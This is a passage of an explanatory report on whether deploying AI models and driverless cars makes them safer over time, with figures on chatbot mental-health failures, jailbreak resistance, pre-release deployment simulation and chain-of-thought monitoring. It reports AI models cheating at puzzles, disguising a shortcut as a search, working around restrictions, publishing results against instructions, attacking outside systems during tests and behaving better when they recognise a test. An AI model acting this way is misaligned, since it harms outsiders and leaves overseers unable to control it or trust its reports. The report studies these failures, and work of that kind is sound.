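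Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of the model's earlier replies. After they allowed for how often those replies had shown the same behaviour, an extra 100 messages still made delusional replies about four percentage points more common and replies that discouraged harm about four points rarer, so length itself seems to matter. When they added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

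OpenAI has reported two improvements. In October 2025, it said that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations in which people asked for self-harm or suicide instructions. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others.

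A model that is already 95% reliable can't improve by 50%, so the May test must have been much harder. It measured whether the model noticed that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later, apparently harmless request. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the gain is hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 60% to 90%, or only from 20% to 30%, which would leave seven in ten replies unsafe.

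The May update also lets ChatGPT keep short, temporary notes about a serious risk and consider them later, to help it recognise warning signs spread across separate conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, this raised the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though OpenAI again did not publish the starting rates. Adults can also choose a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems to need support. OpenAI still describes recognising slowly emerging risk as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

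The long-conversation problem therefore appears to be partly fixed. Moore and colleagues' results don't show that the May update failed, because they tested GPT-5.4, which came before it, and did so without the memory and other features of the ChatGPT app. Leaving out those features may also have made the models behave better in the test than they do in real use. GPT-4o behaved considerably better in the test than the chatbots had in the original conversations, and Moore and colleagues suggest that features such as memory may explain some of the difference.

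### Lawsuits and tests with teenagers

Lawsuits against OpenAI have increased while these test results have improved. By February 2026, a California court had combined several mental health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. In June, several states demanded information about user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Florida has sued OpenAI separately.

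The number of lawsuits can rise even if the failure rate does not. ChatGPT has more users than it had in 2025, publicity encourages families to look through old conversations, and a suit can follow a death by a year or more. Many of the best-known cases involve GPT-4o, so lawsuits could keep arriving long after newer models improved. The claims are also unproven. But the cases can make complete conversations public, which gives outsiders a rare chance to see how a serious failure developed.

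Recent reports about teenagers are more directly relevant to current safeguards. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a failure in the alerts that OpenAI had promoted as part of its parental controls. A test of this kind can show that a safeguard fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. The alert failure is still worrying because the alerts are meant to bring in another person when a good reply from the model is not enough.

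### Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations

Some serious harm builds up without an obvious crisis. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a person's beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or make personal decisions for them. They used other Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. Anthropic reported these approximate rates:

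| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against them, or a user might let Claude make decisions in many parts of their life. The rates of such cases measure potential harm. Signs that users had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

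The risk was concentrated in a few subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. As with the teenagers on Instagram, the average is low but the rate is much higher for some people.

To see how the rates changed, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic does not keep ordinary ones for long. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within riskier subjects, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't explain the increase.

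This finding counts against any claim that chat models became steadily safer through use, but it doesn't show that Claude got worse. The people who rate conversations may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. Better models could also produce the rise by making fewer basic mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month. They rate 600 of these because Claude made a basic mistake, and 20 of the other 400 are potentially disempowering. If a new model halves the basic mistakes, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 20 make up 2.9% of the total instead of 2%.

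Users gave potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-ups than average, much as they had with GPT-4o's flattery. Their ratings fell below average when they showed signs of having acted on Claude's words against their own values. But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Thumbs-down ratings could therefore help Anthropic find messages that people regretted sending, but would be nearly useless for finding delusions.

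Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. If the rise in rated conversations reflects ordinary use, a related harm became more common even as sycophancy became rarer. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time and may miss patterns that develop over many exchanges. OpenAI found a similar weakness in long conversations.

### Are safeguards against misuse harder to defeat?

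The clearest improvement in safeguards against misuse appears in tests of leading models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards across a whole category of dangerous requests. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the second took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as ten minutes for the first model and seven hours for the second.

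That gain applied only to certain kinds of request. Davies, who works at the institute, reports that it took about five hours to get around safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes to get around those against other harmful content. Developers had sensibly put most effort into the gravest danger. He also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so newer, more capable models aren't automatically secure.

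Later tests don't show a second leap of that size. In spring 2026, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing the model's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and blocked each attack before release.

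These times aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier tests covered different dangers and the testers have gained experience. If attackers are improving, a constant six hours would mean that the safeguards are improving too. But a jailbreak can be reused, so once one attacker has spent six hours finding it, others may not have to. Testers found a new universal jailbreak in every round, which suggests that each repair blocked the attacks OpenAI knew about and left others open.

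An outside comparison gives more encouraging results for the finished product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost to an attacker of getting reliable help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. It did find cheaper ones for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models. An attacker can choose the weakest model, so improvements at two companies reduce the overall danger much less than they reduce the danger from those companies' own products.

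The gains are also weak evidence that learning from deployment makes models safer, since hired experts found many of these faults before the public had access. Developers may have learned from real misuse which dangers to take seriously, but the public results don't show how much of the improvement came from that and how much came from testing before release.

### Did the repairs carry over to new failures?

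Improvements in how models respond to users in crisis have only partly extended to less direct requests. Transluce found that recent models usually recognise open despair, yet many will help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggest that the user is writing about their own. In the few remaining cases where models helped people prepare for death, they often treated the request as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. The models seem to have learned to respond well when someone asks for support, but not always to recognise when someone making a different request also needs it.

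Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful content now often appear in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek help and then supply the text they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied it with no warning. But a test that only checks whether the reply mentions a crisis line would count it as a success. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says "there are always going to be failures" and argues for anticipating them.

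Some other faults have hardly changed between versions. The UK institute gave successive OpenAI models cybersecurity puzzles with clear rules and recorded how often they cheated, for example by taking a prohibited shortcut. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If the later models had a similar number of runs, chance could easily explain the differences. A model that breaks rules to finish a task could do real damage when it has access to a company's computers, although cheating at a puzzle is not itself a serious failure.

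The October 2025 update to GPT-5 had uneven effects outside mental health. Scores in OpenAI's system card addendum imply that failures fell by more than half on tests of sexual content, but by only 15% for threatening harassment and 5% for threatening hate speech, while failures on extremism rose slightly. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate at which the model made things up rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI may have changed other things in the same update, so these figures don't show that the work on mental health caused the gains or the losses.

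## Can the same failures be found before the public is exposed?

Developers can find many common failures before a public release, especially by running the new version on situations recorded during earlier use. Rare failures are much harder to find this way, though developers can use mathematics to help estimate how often some will occur. Testing is also risky, because AI agents have attacked outside computer systems during tests.

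### Testing a car that isn't in control

Engineers can run a car's software through the same near-collision thousands of times in a simulator, changing a cyclist's speed or a parked van's position, without endangering anyone. They can also simulate events that no car in the fleet has recorded. Tech Brew reports that companies create synthetic data to prepare for dangerous weather and broken traffic equipment. But a simulator covers only the kinds of events that its designers or their programs can generate, and its pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

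Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, thinks collecting rare cases one by one works badly because new ones keep turning up, such as somebody walking down the street with a disco ball. He would rather have software that can reason about unfamiliar situations, as a newly qualified 16-year-old driver can, and he expects this to take far less data. If he is right, a simulator doesn't need to include every rare case, only enough of them to test how the software handles situations it hasn't encountered before. That would also weaken the case for learning from a large public fleet. But Olson offers no crash figures to support his view.

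Silent running uses real roads instead. A person drives the car while the new software receives the sensor data and computes what it would do, but doesn't control the steering or brakes. Engineers then study the moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver. This adds almost no risk to ordinary driving, and a car maker could do it in customers' cars. A million cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would cover 10 billion miles in a year, more than the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to measure a death rate.

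Those miles would not give a death rate, however, because software that isn't controlling the car cannot cause a crash. If the software would have changed lanes two seconds before the driver did, the recording from then on shows how other road users responded to the driver, and engineers can only simulate how they would have responded to the software. Silent running is therefore better at revealing faults visible in a single decision, such as failing to notice a pedestrian, than faults that develop as road users react to each other. A disagreement between the software and the driver is also not always a software error, since the driver may have been wrong.

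A replay test has the same limitation, but it could probably have caught Waymo's school-bus fault. Waymo could have run its August 2025 update on recordings of earlier stops for school buses and checked whether the software decided to drive on. The test would not have needed to simulate what happened next, because the failure was the decision to drive on.

### Expert attackers and simulated customers

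Experts who attack a chat model, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers do, can provoke failures that ordinary users would rarely cause. Their work shows that a failure is possible and how much effort it takes to cause, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. They may also miss failures they are not looking for.

Developers can instead have another model play the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tested 29 configurations of a customer-service agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. It also compared simulated and real results for four versions of an agent. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 26% of the time. The simulated customers were also far more talkative than real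 ones, writing 200 words or more in 15% of conversations, compared with 0.1% for real customers.

### Running a new model on old conversations

OpenAI avoids much of this problem by using messages that real people wrote. It has developed a replay test for chat models, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

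1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it becomes the forecast for the new model.
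5. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Because the conversations are sampled at random, the results reflect ordinary use, unlike those from OpenAI's usual tests, which are deliberately difficult. Ordinary conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost all standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

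Replaying old conversations can also reveal new kinds of failure. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a form of cheating that appeared with that model. Researchers later simulated the model's release and found that their audit would have caught the behaviour in advance.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Half of their forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast between about 7 and 15.

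The paper also compared simulation with OpenAI's usual tests. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content covered by both methods rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in real use. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the usual tests did so in seven.

Simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2 predicted the rates for GPT-5.4 about as well, on average, as simulation did (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do poorly in categories picked because their rates changed.

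The forecasts that the researchers published before GPT-5.4's release were not clearly more accurate than either the usual tests or an assumption of no change. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and recorded new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They then found errors in their comparison data, and correcting these made the advantage over the usual tests less certain. They reported all of this openly, but the method has not yet been shown to work on forecasts made entirely in advance.

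Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the calculator trick. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the test setup and the real product, one of which they have since fixed. They estimate that without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

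### Did real failures become rarer?

OpenAI had to measure failures in real use to check its forecasts. The results are some of the best public evidence on whether ChatGPT became safer per reply. The table covers only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer, and shows how many replies per 100,000 contained each kind of forbidden content.

| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
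|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
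| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Six of the nine kinds were more common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5. Both kinds of wrongdoing fell by more than half and self-harm content by about a third, which are valuable gains. But sexual content involving minors, also among the gravest categories, became five times as common. These figures don't show steady improvement through deployment.

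Part of the change could come from users asking for different things. Simulation helps separate this from changes in the model, because it keeps the users' messages fixed. In simulation, hateful replies rose from 14.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, while violent wrongdoing fell from 26.2 to 15.9. So both changes seem to come at least partly from the model itself. The rates also varied a good deal during each release, partly because OpenAI adjusts its products after launch, so small differences between versions mean little.

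Emotional reliance is a more worrying case. OpenAI had worked hard to reduce it in October 2025, but the rate rose from 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. Simulation had forecast a fall to 10.6.

### How much earlier use does the method need?

Deployment simulation depends on conversations from earlier releases. This supports part of the argument for deploy-to-learn, because it shows that records of one model's use can help a developer test the next. But once those records exist, a developer can find many common failures in a new model before the public uses it.

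Older records provide much of the same benefit, though recent ones clearly work better. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. When the test with WildChat was used to predict which of two models would misbehave more, it was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers can use WildChat too.

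Old conversations are of little help in predicting how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. The method also replaces only the last reply, so the new model starts from a conversation that the old model helped to shape. The method may therefore miss problems that build up over a long exchange, as delusions can. Simulating several turns in early experiments did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

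Agents that use tools are harder to test, because giving an unreleased model access to real files and websites could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the relevant code and records of past tool use. The imitations became so realistic that a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

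OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 different requests for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, and it refuses them all. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from the same requests by measuring how close each one came to getting the instructions.

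A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it usually refuses might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate p by sending the same request many times. For one particular answer, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest p. Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one request in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 requests gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but the risk in a deployment with 100,000 requests depends on Q(100,000). To extrapolate, the researchers turn each p into a score, which rises as p rises:

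ψ = −log(−log p)

They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the share of requests that score above a high value of ψ follows a simple pattern:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one request in n exceeds:

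ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. For the original probabilities, this means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves each time:

| Requests, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | How the testers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
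| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

None of the test requests is likely to succeed, but among 100,000 similar requests the testers should expect to find one that works about 10% of the time. Even if a million requests each have only a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is also a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

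Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands, although this matters less when both the forecast and the true probability are tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, 75% of their predictions about whether the most effective request would work more than half the time were correct.

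A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding which dangers to investigate, but not when promising that a product is safe. A forecast of one incident a month could mean ten a month or about one a year. Still, the method can help identify a possible failure before anyone has seen it, which counting failures can't do.

The method has been tried only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a popular chat model may handle millions of times as many requests as the test. It also assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test, which is least likely when people misuse the model deliberately.

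Deployment simulation can find a failure that nobody had thought of if it is common enough. Jones and colleagues' method can estimate the rate of a rare failure, but testers must already know which behaviour to measure. Neither method is likely to find a failure that is both rare and unforeseen.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Limited internal use can reveal unforeseen failures without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored the model. Where earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, this one often kept trying until it found a way around it. It sometimes reached a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's tests before this internal release had missed these failures.

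OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole task rather than one action at a time and can pause the model and alert the user. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be low-severity, although one missed action would have been more disruptive if it hadn't timed out.

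OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not say how many tasks the model had done in that time, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate before or after the repair. The replay is also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to the same kinds of incident.

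OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment. It supports learning from use, because monitored use by staff revealed failures that the tests had missed, and the company fixed at least some of them. But it is weak support for public deployment, because these failures could be found without the public. They came from the model's persistence, and the model was just as persistent when OpenAI's own engineers used it.

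Failures that depend on who is using the model may not appear while only staff have access. This is a reason to expand access in stages and pause whenever a new group of users reveals a serious problem. Internal use can also affect people outside the company. In one incident, the model published its results on a public website despite an instruction to share them only internally, and outsiders had used the work before OpenAI could withdraw it.

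### Stopping a release, and testing that harms outsiders

Internal tests can also lead a company to cancel a release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. The case shows that testing can protect the public from a worse model, and that years of deployment data don't guarantee each new model will be safer than the last.

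Other tests have gone wrong and affected outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July 2026. The evaluation exposed dangerous behaviour, but only after the agents had reached another company's systems, so withholding a model from the public does not by itself keep the public safe.

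The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar problem of its own in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a cybersecurity test, it gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October, it was able to resume most of its testing.

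A test that closely resembles real use is more likely to show how an agent will behave, but giving the agent real access lets it do real damage. OpenAI's imitation tools are one way to reduce that danger, provided that agents can't get out of the simulated environment.

### Will developers still notice the failures?

All these methods depend on noticing when a model misbehaves, as does learning from deployment. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by examining its actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working), or both.

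This kind of monitoring is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour in the models AISI tests before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how much models can control the content of the reasoning they do write. Better initial training and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over written reasoning, as can training on text from other models. The researchers call both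 measures imperfect but expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

Losing access to this reasoning might not matter much for detecting simple failures. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the model that graded the WildChat replies, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. Detecting deliberate deception is more likely to require the reasoning, because a deceptive action can look innocent without it.

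Weaker monitoring can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times in a million tasks and monitors catch 80 cases. A year later, newer agents misbehave 120 times in as many tasks, but monitors catch only 60. Recorded misbehaviour would have fallen by 25%, although actual misbehaviour had risen by 20%. To detect this, a developer could plant known failures among ordinary tasks and measure how many its monitors catch, much as airports test screeners with dummy weapons. However, the planted failures would have to resemble those that agents produce, and the failures that monitors miss are the hardest to imitate.

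## When is harm now justified by a safer system later?

Judged by total harm, extra harm now is justified only if the release later prevents more harm than it caused. A system that is already safer than what it replaces does not need this justification, because it prevents harm from its first day. The best-known calculation in this debate is about driverless cars, and its case for early release depends less on learning from use than it first seems to.

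### The RAND model

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compares three policies for releasing driverless cars. One would allow sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others would wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model estimates yearly road deaths from how much people drive, how quickly they switch to driverless cars, and how safe driverless and human-driven cars become.

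Kalra and Groves compared two policies across hundreds of possible futures: allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and waiting until they are much safer. Over 30 years or more, the 10% policy always saved at least as many lives as waiting, and in some futures it saved over half a million more.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers switch to them faster, so they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

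According to RAND's article, cars improve faster the more they drive. RAND's model cannot confirm this, because users enter the rate of safety improvement as an assumption (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). The model calculates what deploying cars to learn from their driving would be worth if it made them safer.

### How much of the gain comes from learning?

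A simplified version of the model can separate the value of learning from the value of starting early. It assumes that human drivers alone would cause 50,000 deaths a year, that the automated share of miles rises in a straight line, and that every automated car gets each improvement immediately. Its totals are within about 7% of RAND's for both futures.

| Release | Safety compared with human drivers | Lives saved by 2070 |
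|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 1,095,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer until 2040, then 90% | 965,000 |
| 2020 | 10% safer throughout | 125,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 540,000 |

If engineers learned nothing from the cars' driving and reached 90% in 2040 through other work, early release would still save 425,000 more lives than waiting. By 2040, automated cars would already be driving 40% of miles, and all of them would get the better software. Learning from use would save another 130,000 lives, less than a quarter of the total advantage.

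But if the cars never improved, early release would save far fewer lives than waiting. That could happen if regulators and buyers were satisfied with 10% and the pressure to improve disappeared. Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that American safety regulation could allow this, because recalls target specific defects and put little pressure on manufacturers to improve a mediocre car.

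Kalra and Groves found that waiting for safer cars leads to few additional deaths only if the cars improve rapidly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record makes such improvement more plausible, because its cars were already much safer than human drivers over their first few million driverless miles, a tiny distance compared with national driving. But that evidence covers injuries in a taxi service on selected streets, so it doesn't establish the same for deaths in cars sold to the public.

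RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had worked on Google's driverless car and co-founded Nuro, a robotics company, and said this did not influence the work. Kalra's conclusion was more cautious than the headline figures. She said the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash against one crash could halt the industry.

### How long does it take to repay early harm?

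The cars released under all three RAND policies are safer than human drivers. When a system starts out more dangerous than what it replaces, the case for releasing it depends much more on how much deployment will improve its safety.

Suppose the status quo causes 100 harms a year, 10 of them serious. A new system causes 120 in its first year, 12 of them serious. Engineers then reduce the total by 20 a year, but only by preventing minor harms.

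| Year | All harms | Running excess over the status quo | Serious harms | Running excess of serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | +20 | 12 | +2 |
| 2 | 100 | +20 | 12 | +4 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 12 | +6 |
| 4 | 60 | −40 | 12 | +8 |
| 5 | 40 | −100 | 12 | +10 |

If all harms count equally, later reductions have offset the system's early excess by the end of year three. But the excess of serious harms is never offset, and it grows by two every year. If the serious harms are deaths and the minor ones are scratched bumpers, the system has made things worse, even though its yearly total of harms has fallen by two thirds.

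In general, a system that starts with E extra harms a year and improves by d a year breaks even after 1 + 2E/d years. Halving the speed of improvement in the example moves the break-even point from year three to year five. A 50% chance that the system never improves has the same effect, averaged over both outcomes. The operator can limit that risk by withdrawing the system if it hasn't improved after two years, by which time it will have caused 40 extra harms.

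If the new system instead caused 90 harms in its first year, including nine serious ones, it would prevent ten harms a year even if nobody ever fixed its faults. The same argument supports Waymo's present service, because IIHS found that its cars already crash less often than human drivers. Learning might justify additional steps, such as moving to harder roads sooner, but the case for the existing service doesn't depend on it.

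In practice, nobody may know whether the system they are releasing is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's method, measuring a death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles of driving, so a regulator could not confirm before release that a car had a 10% lower death rate. A policy of allowing cars that are only slightly safer could therefore also let in cars that are slightly more dangerous.

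### The argument from small early fleets

Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, argues that even a dangerous start could be worthwhile because few of the cars are on the road when they are least safe. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, he imagines a car that kills one person per million miles, 80 times the human rate. Testing it for 100 million miles would kill 100 people. If the mature car killed one person per 500 million miles, replacing a trillion miles of human driving would cut deaths from 12,500 to 2,000.

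On these figures, the testing would save as many lives as it took if it brought the mature fleet forward by about three and a half days. But if one of those deaths caused a backlash that delayed the mature fleet by a year, 10,500 more people would die. Uber had to stop all its testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018.

Templeton favours taking risks that speed up development, but he does not recommend recklessness. He would avoid risks that money could remove, for example by paying for good safety drivers. He concedes that if driverless cars never become safer than human drivers, the early deaths will have brought no benefit. His calculation is weakest where developers could learn the same lessons almost as quickly from safer methods, such as replay tests.

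### Who bears the risk?

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have raised several objections to this kind of accounting. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that automated cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough.

A falling death total can hide a transfer of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical in which total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. Suppose annual deaths fell from 40,000 to 20,000, while pedestrian deaths rose from 7,000 to 14,000. Deaths among people in vehicles would fall by 27,000 a year, while deaths among pedestrians, many of whom might never ride in an automated car, would rise by 7,000.

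Deploying a system to learn from its use can also shift risk from future road users to present ones. Koopman and Widen ask how far to discount a benefit that is distant and may never arrive. They add that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", because the law judges each act separately.

The choice of comparison can also hide harm. Suppose old cars cause 100 deaths over some distance, and new cars with automatic emergency braking cause 80 when people drive them and 90 when a computer does. The computer looks 10% safer than the old fleet, but it causes 12.5% more deaths than people driving the same new cars. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the safety gained from the brakes offsets the harm from the computer's mistakes.

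Koopman would replace the single total with a set of minimum requirements. A car should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, should not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and should not break traffic laws without good reason. Once a car meets the requirement on overall harm, he, like Kalra and Groves, sees no reason to hold it back until that figure improves further.

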